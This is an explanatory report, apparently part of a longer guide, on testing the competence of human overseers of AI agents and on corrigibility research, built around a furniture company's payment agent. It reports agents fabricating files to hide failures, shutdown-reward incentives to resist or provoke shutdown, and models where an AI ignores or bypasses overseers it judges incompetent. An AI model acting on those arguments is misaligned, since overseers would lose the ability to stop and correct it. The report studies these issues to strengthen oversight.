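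NIST is considering a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. In their February concept paper, Booth and colleagues sought advice on how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action. They also asked how to link an agent's identity to that of the human who approves its work. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

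By mid-November, NIST had published a summary of the comments but not a draft project description, according to the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".) The first phase would cover agents inside a company but not external agents from untrusted sources, so it would give the furniture company little help with a supplier's agent that disputes an invoice. The concept paper's questions cover how to identify the human approver, but not how to establish that the approver is competent.

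## Setting and testing the competence of people who oversee AI

The furniture company's software can check whether a clerk holds a current credential, but someone first has to decide what the clerk must be able to do to earn it. European Union law will soon require some overseers to be competent, but it leaves companies to define competence and decide how to test for it.

### The legal minimum in the European Union

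The AI Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The design must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
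- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure

The second item requires only awareness, and the doctors in the knee-scan experiment followed wrong advice even though researchers had warned them about it.

Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It doesn't prescribe an examination, a licence, a number of training hours or a date for retesting. A company that showed its overseers a one-hour video could argue that it had complied, and a regulator would have little in the wording to judge that claim by.

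Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that Article 14 requires overseers to be capable, but outsiders can see only whether a company followed procedures, such as appointing an overseer and holding a training session. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, concludes that a supplier of human backup can prove its worth only by promising to pay if the backup fails. That promise gives the supplier good reason to choose its people carefully. But a company can also test its overseers directly and get the result before anything goes wrong.

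The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 1% of the false matches, but also only 81% of the true ones. Much of the benefit disappears if the second checker sees the first one's answer, or if a blurred photograph misleads both. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

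None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission will issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and these could add detail on competence.

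An agent that only pays invoices probably falls outside both groups. The furniture company would still have a duty to support its staff's AI literacy, but the same regulation weakened that duty. Companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, and under the new text they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. So the furniture company will have to write its own standard.

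### Writing a standard for one system

Gaube and colleagues' framework sets out a useful sequence for human oversight, in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to act and, if so, intervenes. For each role, they recommend that the organisation record the abilities the person needs, their authority, the thresholds at which they should act and whom they should turn to with problems they can't handle.

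A requirement such as "understands how the agent works" is too vague to test. The furniture company could instead write down things that an examiner can watch Ana, the veto clerk, do:

| What the clerk must do | What the examiner looks for | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Understand version 7 of the agent | She explains why a cancelled payment can return to the queue | No limit |
| Notice a suspicious payment | She picks out wrong amounts, duplicate invoices and changed bank accounts | 3 minutes from when it enters the queue |
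| Decide what to do | She vetoes clear errors, and stops the agent if the purchasing manager must settle a question first | 4 minutes |
| Carry out the veto | She cancels the payment, marks the invoice as disputed and confirms that it hasn't come back | 1 minute |

The time limits come from the bank, which releases each payment ten minutes after the agent queues it. The three stages add up to eight minutes, leaving two to spare. If Ana checked the queue only every six minutes, the same work could take eleven minutes, and she would be too late however good her judgement was. The standard therefore has to cover both how often she checks the queue and how well she decides.

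A clerk can fail a test without being at fault. Gaube and colleagues ask separately whether overseers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. If Ana misses a changed bank account because the screen doesn't show account numbers, the company should fix the screen. If the number is there but she overlooks it, a clearer layout or more practice may help. If she sees the change and assumes that suppliers often switch banks, she needs to learn how invoice fraud works.

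People with other powers over the agent should meet different standards. A supervisor who redirects the agent must phrase instructions that it carries out correctly, so the examiner should check what the agent does in response. The engineers who reconfigure the agent work over weeks and look for patterns across many cases, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. An examiner could give them a month of logs in which the agent slightly overpays one supplier every time, and see whether they notice the overpayments.

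Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They report that it exposed problems people might otherwise have overlooked, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem for the other to handle. Any company that appoints two overseers, including to comply with the AI Act's biometric rule, should write down what each must examine alone.

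### Testing with planted faults

To test Ana, the clerk, the company can take several hundred past invoices whose correct payments it has since confirmed. It runs a copy of the agent on them with a dummy bank account and plants faults in some. Ana then works through the queue at normal speed, with the usual phone calls and emails. An examiner counts the faults she misses and the correct payments she blocks.

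Signal detection theory uses both counts to measure how well a candidate tells good payments from bad:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-override rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The trained overseer in the earlier worked example caught 80% of errors and wrongly overrode 1% of good actions, which gives a *d′* of about 3.2. The untrained one caught 50% and wrongly overrode 5%, for a *d′* of about 1.6. A third candidate who caught 80% but wrongly overrode 21% would also score about 1.6. That person catches as many errors as the trained overseer but is no better than the untrained one at telling them apart, only quicker to object.

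The company also has to decide how many faults to plant. If a clerk's true catch rate is *p*, the chance of catching *n* independent faults in a row is *pⁿ*. A clerk who catches exactly 90% of faults has a 5.2% chance of catching 28 in a row and a 4.7% chance of catching 29. A run of 29 therefore gives 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%. To show a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, the clerk must catch 59 in a row, and to show at least 99%, 299.

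The 95% confidence means that someone who catches 90% of faults or fewer will pass at most about one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that a particular clerk who passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. Retakes weaken the guarantee, since someone who catches exactly 90% and has three tries has a 13% chance of passing at least once. A company that allows retakes should use new faults in each one and make it harder to pass by luck.

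A perfect run is also a harsh requirement. A very good clerk who catches 98% of faults will fail the 29-fault test nearly half the time. The company can allow a few misses without relaxing the standard if it plants more faults:

| Misses allowed | Faults planted | Chance of passing for someone who catches 90% | Chance of passing for someone who catches 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 4.7% | 56% |
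| 1 | 46 | 4.8% | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 4.9% | 88% |

The last version is usually worth the extra hour or two, because failing a good clerk costs the company a qualified person.

The same calculation applies to false overrides. A clerk who approves 59 correct payments without blocking any has shown, with 95% confidence, a false-override rate of 5% or less. Showing a rate of 1% or less takes 299 correct payments. The 5% limit is probably enough for a veto, where a mistake leads to a phone call, but the company needs the 1% limit for a takeover, which cost $2,000 when mistaken in the worked example.

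In a test with 29 faults and 59 correct payments, about a third of the cases would contain a fault. In the worked example, the agent erred only once in a hundred actions, and people search less carefully for things they rarely find. Matching that rate would take 2,900 cases, or about 97 hours at two minutes each, which is too long for one sitting.

The company can get closer by hiding planted faults in everyday work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call these canaries and suggest that missing one should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The company should tell its clerks that it plants faults, but not when, and its software must block any planted payment that a clerk approves. At two a week, planting 29 would take about 15 weeks, but the results would show how Ana performs on an ordinary day.

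Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring of this kind is workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the results to judge performance. People also change their behaviour to suit a measure once their jobs depend on it. A clerk who loses bonus pay for each missed canary will start blocking anything slightly odd. She has less reason to do this if the company also counts false overrides, or if it uses the results mainly to fix screens and workloads.

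### Faults nobody thought to plant

The arithmetic is valid only if the planted faults are a random sample of the faults the clerk will meet at work. Nobody can draw that sample, because some of those faults haven't happened yet. If Ana always overlooks changed bank accounts and the test contains only wrong amounts, she can catch all 29 and still let a fraud through at work. Simulator training failed to prepare the operators at Three Mile Island in much the same way.

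The faults used in a test should vary in kind. A clerk who spots one misplaced decimal point will probably spot the rest, so a test with 29 of them is little better than a test with one. If the company wants 95% confidence in a 90% catch rate for each of five kinds of fault, it needs 29 of each, or 145 in total. A small company could save effort by setting that standard only for the kinds that could ruin it.

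The examiner can get some idea of how a candidate handles surprises by leaving a few kinds of fault out of the training and using them only in the test. Someone outside the training team should write these faults. If a clerk catches 19 of 20 familiar faults but 11 of 20 unfamiliar ones, the second result is the better guide to how she will handle the agent's next new mistake. It is still imperfect, because a person had to imagine the unfamiliar faults too.

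Real faults may also be harder to see than planted ones. If an examiner changes the amount on a finished payment, the agent's explanation will still give the right figure, and the mismatch reveals the fault. When the agent makes its own mistake, it may write a fluent explanation that supports the mistake. The examiner can imitate this by altering the invoice before the agent reads it, so that the agent both makes the error and explains it.

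Mitchell and colleagues give two further reasons for caution. In experiments, agents have hidden failures by fabricating files or using other sources in place of ones they couldn't open. Developers may also train agents on users' approvals. If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, that training can favour outputs that look right over ones that are right. The remaining errors would then be those that overseers tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened in a deployed agent. A company can still guard against it by checking some approved payments against the bank statement and adding any errors it finds to the next test.

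### Keeping the credential current

Passing a test on one version of an agent is weak evidence that a person can oversee the next. When a provider releases version 8, the furniture company could run versions 7 and 8 on the same few hundred old invoices and examine every payment on which they differ. If version 8 makes no new kind of error and its controls work the same way, the clerks' existing credentials can remain valid. If it newly confuses two suppliers with similar names, the clerks need to practise catching that error and take a test that includes it.

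A short retest is weak evidence of competence. A clerk who catches ten new faults out of ten has shown, with 95% confidence, a catch rate of only about 74% or better. That may be enough for a veto clerk when anyone can stop the agent, but it is hardly enough for someone who takes over from it. If the provider updates the agent monthly, faults planted in everyday work can't supply the missing evidence, because a company that plants two a week will plant only eight or nine before the next update. They are more useful for noticing that a clerk's performance has slipped. To certify people on a substantially new version, the company needs another full test.

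Overseers also lose skills when the agent does the work for them, as pilots do when they rarely fly by hand. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the better a machine is, the less ready its operators are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying job without AI. Ana could process one morning's invoices by hand each month to remind herself what a normal invoice from each supplier looks like.

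An overseer's attention can also fail during a single afternoon. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for when an agent asks for permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Reading the request, tracking the agent's plan and foreseeing what might go wrong all take effort, and most requests turn out to be fine.

The simplest remedy is to limit how many requests each clerk checks. If a careful check takes three minutes, 200 requests take ten hours, so a clerk who clears that many in a normal working day must be skimming. Six hours of checking allows 120. The company can lighten the work further by having the agent present related payments together. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest enforced breaks and rotation between tasks.

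Some signs of fatigue show up in the records. A clerk may spend less time on each payment while approving just as many, or take no longer over a complicated invoice than a simple one. She may stop opening the purchase order when the sums are large. A fall in her veto rate is harder to interpret, because the agent may have improved. If she vetoes less but still catches planted faults, the agent probably has improved.

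The company could set a limit based on evidence by comparing catch rates early and late in a shift. It would need about 60 planted faults in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 70%. A furniture maker with two clerks would take over a year to collect that many results at its usual pace, but the agent's provider could pool anonymous results from hundreds of customers.

Another approach is to have the clerk read the invoice and enter the amount she would pay before she sees the agent's proposal. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. It also slows every check, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. The company could use it only for new suppliers and large sums.

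Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on earlier research to argue for a broad set of remedies, but they did not test the set. Much of what they cite about AI agents is early or comes from users' own accounts. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives its user a result to judge, while an agent asks its user to authorise actions in a plan that is still running. That difference is real, but a clerk may well learn which requests deserve attention, and a company that plants faults will find out whether she has.

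### When tasks grow too long to check

Ana can check a payment in a few minutes because it is a small job with an invoice and an order to compare. But agents increasingly do jobs that would take a person days. The evaluation group METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if a model has a 50% chance of completing it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the horizon had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It was doubling about every 3.6 months.

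If that pace held for another year, the horizon would grow tenfold, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Suppose reviewing a task takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do it. In a 40-hour week, one reviewer could then check about fifteen 27-hour tasks, but only one or two 270-hour tasks. By definition, the model fails half of all tasks at the length of its horizon, so a person or another system has to identify the failures.

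The exact figures are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error could put the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

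The tasks AI can complete in ordinary work may also be much shorter than test results suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's measurements with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those supported by OpenAI's data and 41 times those supported by Google's. By those figures, companies have more time to prepare than the extrapolation suggests, although the tasks they hand over to AI are still getting longer.

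Length is also a poor measure of how hard a task is to check. An agent might spend the equivalent of a week reconciling a year of accounts, and a clerk could check the total against the bank's balance in a minute. A decision to trust a new supplier might take the agent seconds and be almost impossible to judge until the timber arrives. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, human overseers seem most useful on work like this, where no automatic check exists.

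Dividing a long task into stages can keep it simple enough for an overseer to check. An agent that is choosing next year's timber suppliers could stop after collecting the bids, after ranking them and before signing anything, and show its evidence each time. The overseer then checks three shorter pieces of work, though this adds some delay. An error can still go unnoticed, for example if the agent leaves out the cheapest bidder and every later step looks sound. Planted faults should therefore include some that a person can find only by comparing two stages.

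METR measures what models can do, not how well a company's own staff can check the results. The company can measure that by repeating the planted-fault test on longer and longer tasks. Suppose its supervisors catch 92% of faults in one-hour tasks, 85% in four-hour tasks and 60% in two-day tasks, and the company requires 80%. It should let the agent work for about four hours between reviews, unless it finds another reliable check. The company can lengthen this interval when better tools arrive, and may need to shorten it when a new model makes subtler mistakes.

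### Reviewing with AI's help

A second AI system can read every step of a two-day task, which no supervisor has time to do. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automating checks that need no judgement, such as whether a payment matches an order. They also suggest comparing an agent's summary with the raw record of its actions, and describe "guardian agents" that could watch for signs that the human reviewer is tiring.

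AI help can also make review worse. Suppose Ana catches 80% of faults when she checks every payment. The company then tells her to check only the payments flagged by an AI reviewer, which flags 80% of the faults. Even if she now catches 90% of the faults she sees, the pair catches 72%, less than the 80% she caught alone. If she still checked every payment and acted on every correct flag, and if her misses were unrelated to the AI's, only 4% of faults would escape them both. But the company would lose most of the time it hoped to save.

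Unrelated mistakes are unlikely if the agent and the reviewer run on the same model. Bauer expresses the problem in a formula for the chance of proving that an AI system failed:

*θ*ₑ = *θ*₀(1 − *ξκ*)

Here *θ*₀ is the chance when the checker shares nothing with the system it checks, *ξ* is how far the two rely on the same underlying model, from 0 to 1, and *κ* is the share of errors they then have in common. In an invented example where *θ*₀ is 90%, both use the same model and half their errors coincide, the chance falls to 45%. Bauer uses the formula to study contracts, but it also describes the reviewer's weakness well. The idea that models share errors comes from other researchers' work, which Bauer draws on. A reviewer built on another company's model should do better, but models from different companies can still share errors, so the company should measure the overlap.

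AI reviewers may also be poor judges of quality. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models, including leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better work by people. An AI reviewer with that preference would be least reliable when comparing an agent's work with a human's correction.

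A common compromise is for the person to review everything the AI flags and a random sample of the rest. When errors are rare, the sample can easily contain none of them. If the AI reviewer misses 20 faults among 9,700 unflagged payments and Ana checks 200 of those payments, she has about a 66% chance of finding no faults, and the company might wrongly conclude that the reviewer misses nothing. Planted faults show how often the reviewer misses faults more quickly, because the company knows how many it planted.

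The final test should therefore cover Ana and the AI reviewer together. The examiner should include some planted faults that the reviewer wrongly approves, to see whether Ana ever disagrees with it, and some correct payments that carry a false warning. Ana should also take part of the test with the reviewer switched off, since it may fail at the same time as the agent. An update to the reviewer can invalidate her credential as easily as an update to the agent can.

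## Whether an AI should obey an override from an unqualified person

The furniture company can test its clerks and have its software check their credentials, but the payment agent could also decide for itself whose orders to obey. It might obey Ana because she is good at spotting wrong payments, and ignore a colleague who usually misjudges them. A simple mathematical model supports this idea. But the agent would then be judging the people who are supposed to correct it.

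### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out the conditions from which much later work starts. A corrigible system:

- tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault
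- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates new systems

Soares and colleagues describe a system that cooperates with whatever its creators regard as a correction, so it should cooperate with an engineer who shuts it down by mistake just as it would with one who has found a real fault.

That cooperation doesn't come automatically, because a system pursuing almost any goal will achieve more of it by continuing to run. An agent that values only paid invoices can't pay any after a shutdown. Designers could reward the agent for shutting down, but the size of the reward is hard to choose. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its ordinary work. If shutting down earns 3, it gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button. If shutting down earns 15, it gains by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by making alarming mistakes on purpose.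 Only a reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of these results and found no design that met all their conditions.

They also doubted that a system would become corrigible just because it was unsure of its goal. Suppose its programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

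### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human, but only the human knows *U*. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

The robot's gain from waiting is:

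Δ = E[*π*(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible, and *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*. The first term is the value of waiting. The second is the value of the better alternative, acting at once or switching off. A perfectly rational human allows every good action and stops every bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with such a human, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. In this model, waiting doesn't make the action less valuable, and the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good.

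Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting for a perfect overseer is worth 8, because she allows the good action and blocks the bad one. If the overseer instead errs with probability *q*, whichever kind of action it is, waiting is worth:

0.8 × (1 − *q*) × 10 − 0.2 × *q* × 20 = 8 − 12*q*

On average, the robot does better by obeying a stop order if the person giving it errs less than one time in three, and by ignoring it if the person errs more often. When someone who errs one time in ten orders a stop, the chance that the action is bad rises from 20% to about 69%, so the robot should obey. When the person errs one time in three, going ahead despite the order is worth exactly 0 on average.

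This is the case for making obedience depend on competence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also derived a formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*:

Δ = *σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*)

Here *π*′ measures how much more willing the human becomes to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. A toddler presses buttons whether or not the car is driving well, so *π*′ is close to zero. The car also has little uncertainty about whether it should drive safely to school, so *σ* is small. That leaves only the second term, the loss from random interruptions.

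### How competent the person has to be

Many ordinary people would meet the one-third threshold. If the overseer wrongly stops a share *f* of good actions and wrongly allows a share *m* of bad ones, waiting is worth 8(1 − *f*) − 4*m*. That comes to 7.12 for the trained overseer in the earlier worked example (*f* = 1%, *m* = 20%) and 5.60 for the untrained one (*f* = 5%, *m* = 50%). Both figures are above 4, so this robot should wait even for the untrained overseer, whom the company would not trust to take over from its agent.

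*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the argument from stopping an AI to orders in general. In its example, a car should yield to its owner when she takes the wheel because it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches it to manual driving by accident.

Milli and colleagues modeled a human who repeatedly gives a robot orders and a robot that decides whether to obey them. The robot treats each order as evidence of what the human wants. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes. If the human does make mistakes, a robot that sometimes disobeys can get better results for the human than one that always obeys. In simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more about what the human wanted, until it followed only orders to take the best action. Its eventual advantage over an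 always-obedient robot was largest with the most error-prone humans, although their erratic orders also made it learn more slowly.

These results depend on the robot having a good model of people. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots that didn't account for some of the things the human cared about. These robots obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. The furniture company's agent, for example, would mistake an order to pay a small supplier early for an error if it didn't know that the company wanted to keep such suppliers in business. Robots that considered irrelevant factors as well as the right ones obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

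Milli and colleagues therefore suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking how often it would have chosen to follow a person's first order. If it would often have disobeyed, its model of people is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

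### The agent as judge of its overseers

An agent that misjudges a person's competence can lose more by ignoring a good overseer than by obeying a poor one. Suppose the agent in the worked example estimates a clerk's error rate at 40% when it is really 10%. It acts at once and gets 4 instead of the 6.8 it would have got by waiting, a loss of 2.8. If it makes the opposite mistake and waits for someone who errs 40% of the time, it gets 3.2 instead of 4, a loss of only 0.8.

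The agent also has to judge its own reliability, because the competence it should require of others depends on how often the agent itself is right. If it thinks the action is good with probability *p*, and the stakes stay the same, waiting is worthwhile only if the overseer's error rate is below 2(1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*).

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value it expects from acting at once | Highest error rate it should accept in an overseer |
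|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.00 | 33% |
| 90% | 7.00 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.50 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.70 | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 0.2% |

An overconfident agent will therefore hold people to too high a standard. Suppose 80% of its proposals are good, but it believes 99% are. A flawless clerk would stop one proposal in five. If the agent counted every disagreement as her mistake, it would estimate her error rate at 20%, ten times its limit, and ignore someone who is always right. A better-designed agent would treat frequent disagreement as a reason to doubt itself, but the company can't be sure that its agent will do so when the agent's reasoning is at fault.

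*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can undo the off-switch result. CIRL is a framework in which a machine learns a human's goals by cooperating with her. In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign in the machine's reward function, and a separate 50% chance that one course of action would be disastrous. In the 5% of cases where both are true, the machine treats a loss of 50 as a gain of 54. It has no uncertainty that a shutdown order could resolve, so it ignores the order. These cases reduce the human's expected reward by 2.5, and the other 95% can add at most 1.9, so her expected reward is negative whatever orders she gives.

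When Carey instead made the machine obey a shutdown order automatically, the human could earn 0.9 on average. That protection failed when the machine could avoid the state in which the button worked. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, and a machine with no incentive to remove or avoid it. He also found a weakness in the trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed. A machine that confuses two different actions may calculate that it predicts the human's orders perfectly, and so pass its own check.

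Carey's criticism applies to judgements of competence. The agent would use its own values and beliefs to decide whether the person ordering it to stop was competent, and people need an override most when those values or beliefs are wrong.

### When nobody would qualify

If agents keep improving, the values in the last column of the table fall towards zero. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time should wait only for someone who errs less than about once in 500 decisions. Few people are that reliable at anything difficult. An agent that followed the rule would then stop accepting overrides, without anyone having decided to give up control.

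Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, proved a related result for a human who never makes a mistake in reasoning. In their game, the human and the AI share the same goal but may know different things. In one example, an AI has obtained a program to delete some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and only the AI knows which version the program suits. The payoffs for running the program are:

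| | Program for old version | Program for new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs new version | −1 | +5 |

The four combinations of the human's version and the program's version are equally likely. If the AI always asks, the human's best strategy is to approve only when she has the new version, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs the old-version program immediately and asks only about the new-version one, the average payoff is 1.75. The AI's best policy is therefore to bypass the human half the time, although she is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the AI.

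Garber and colleagues also showed that an AI never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. In their model, the only reason for the AI to consult a person is that the person has information it lacks, as the purchasing manager does when she remembers an unwritten agreement. Yet in some of their games, the AI deferred less when the human knew more.

These models assume that the AI has the human's goals, but an off switch is meant to protect against cases where it doesn't. Some related proofs also assume a better overseer than any company could hire. For example, *Human Control* (2023) proves that a value-learning system will shut down when it should if certain conditions hold, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

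The argument that nobody would qualify is also weaker when the possible harm is large. Consider an agent that is right 99% of the time and gains 10 when it is right, but loses 900 when it is wrong. Acting at once is worth 9.9 − 9 = 0.9 on average, while waiting for a person's decision is worth 9.9 − 18.9*q*, where *q* is the chance that the person errs. The agent should therefore wait for anyone who errs less than about 48% of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. So even a very capable agent has reason to accept correction from ordinary people on its most dangerous decisions, provided that it neither overlooks nor misjudges the possible loss.

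As agents improve, the case for letting them work without routine approval gets stronger. Improvement is a much weaker reason to let an agent decide when people are no longer allowed to stop it. A company should not believe that its agent is right 99.9% of the time until someone has checked that figure against results, and the company needs to be able to stop the agent if the figure turns out to be wrong.

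*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes a problem for AI that greatly exceeds human ability, which is that a corrigible system would have to accept limits it could overcome. Either it values accepting them, which means developers have already solved the hard problem of giving it the right values, or its design makes evasion impossible, which nobody has demonstrated at that level of ability. The paper also considers whether such a system might accept correction because it recognised the value of keeping people's trust, but people would have no obvious way to tell it from a system waiting for a better moment to resist.

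### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators that build products on Claude, and the users. Claude should trust them roughly in that order, although operators may not turn it against its users. It should treat text in documents and emails as information, so an instruction in an invoice to pay a different account has no authority.

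OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction an authority level, and when two instructions conflict, the model follows the one with the higher level. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that neither users nor developers can override a few hard rules, such as the one against helping to build a bomb. Users can override many lower-level defaults. For example, someone who asks the model to insult them for fun can usually set aside its default against abuse.

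In September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide its models from 2027 onwards (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The draft bans certain actions, and Microsoft has asked for feedback on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*), but this ranking doesn't settle conflicts between two people.

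All three companies have special rules for stopping a model. Anthropic's first core value for Claude, as Lawfare summarises it, is to avoid undermining appropriate human oversight. Claude may refuse work that it considers wrong and may object to being shut down, but it should not resist through deception or sabotage. Even if somebody has stolen the model, Claude should stop helping but not resist a shutdown. Anthropic also asks Claude to be more careful with requests to loosen its behaviour than with requests to be more cautious. OpenAI tells its models not to adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own. When a model works independently, OpenAI's rules call for a set time or condition at which all activity ends unless someone renews it. Microsoft's draft, as THE Journal reports it, requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

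Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's rules require the person who orders an AI to stop to be competent, and the reported summary of Microsoft's draft includes no such requirement. Anthropic, which is the most explicit about its reasons, bases its final say over Claude on its legal responsibility for the model rather than on any special wisdom, and considers it dangerous for a model to choose a different overseer for itself. This is close to the view that override power belongs to owners. In OpenAI's system, an instruction's authority depends mainly on its source, so an experienced accountant and a new clerk have equal authority if both type as users.

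A person's qualifications can affect how much an AI will do for them. For example, an operator can tell Claude to believe what users say about their occupations, so someone who says she is a nurse may get fuller answers about drug doses. But someone who isn't a nurse can still tell Claude to stop.

These rankings could lead an agent to ignore a stop request that its company wants it to obey. Suppose the furniture company tells its agent to finish every payment run, and Ben tells it to stop during one. If the agent treats his message as an ordinary user instruction, the company's order outranks it. The company should therefore write its rule that any employee may stop the agent into the agent's instructions as well as into its access system.

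### Leaving credentials to the access system

The developers' rules fit a division of labour in which the model never has to judge anyone's skill. The company decides who is qualified, and its access system checks credentials before passing on a veto, a redirect or a reconfiguration. The model stops when any authorised principal tells it to, without first assessing whether that person is right, but it may decline a new order that would do serious harm.

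The reason to treat a stop differently from a new order is the same as in the furniture company's rules. A mistaken stop usually does far less harm than a mistaken new order, so a model that may refuse the new order but not the stop can prevent some of the worst mistakes without becoming hard to turn off.

An AI can accept every authorised stop without obeying everybody. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. The agent that deleted its files for a stranger using its owner's name was submissive. At the furniture company, the AI should accept a stop sent from Ben's login but not one written in a supplier's email, because the access system can check a login far more reliably than a language model can guess who wrote a message.

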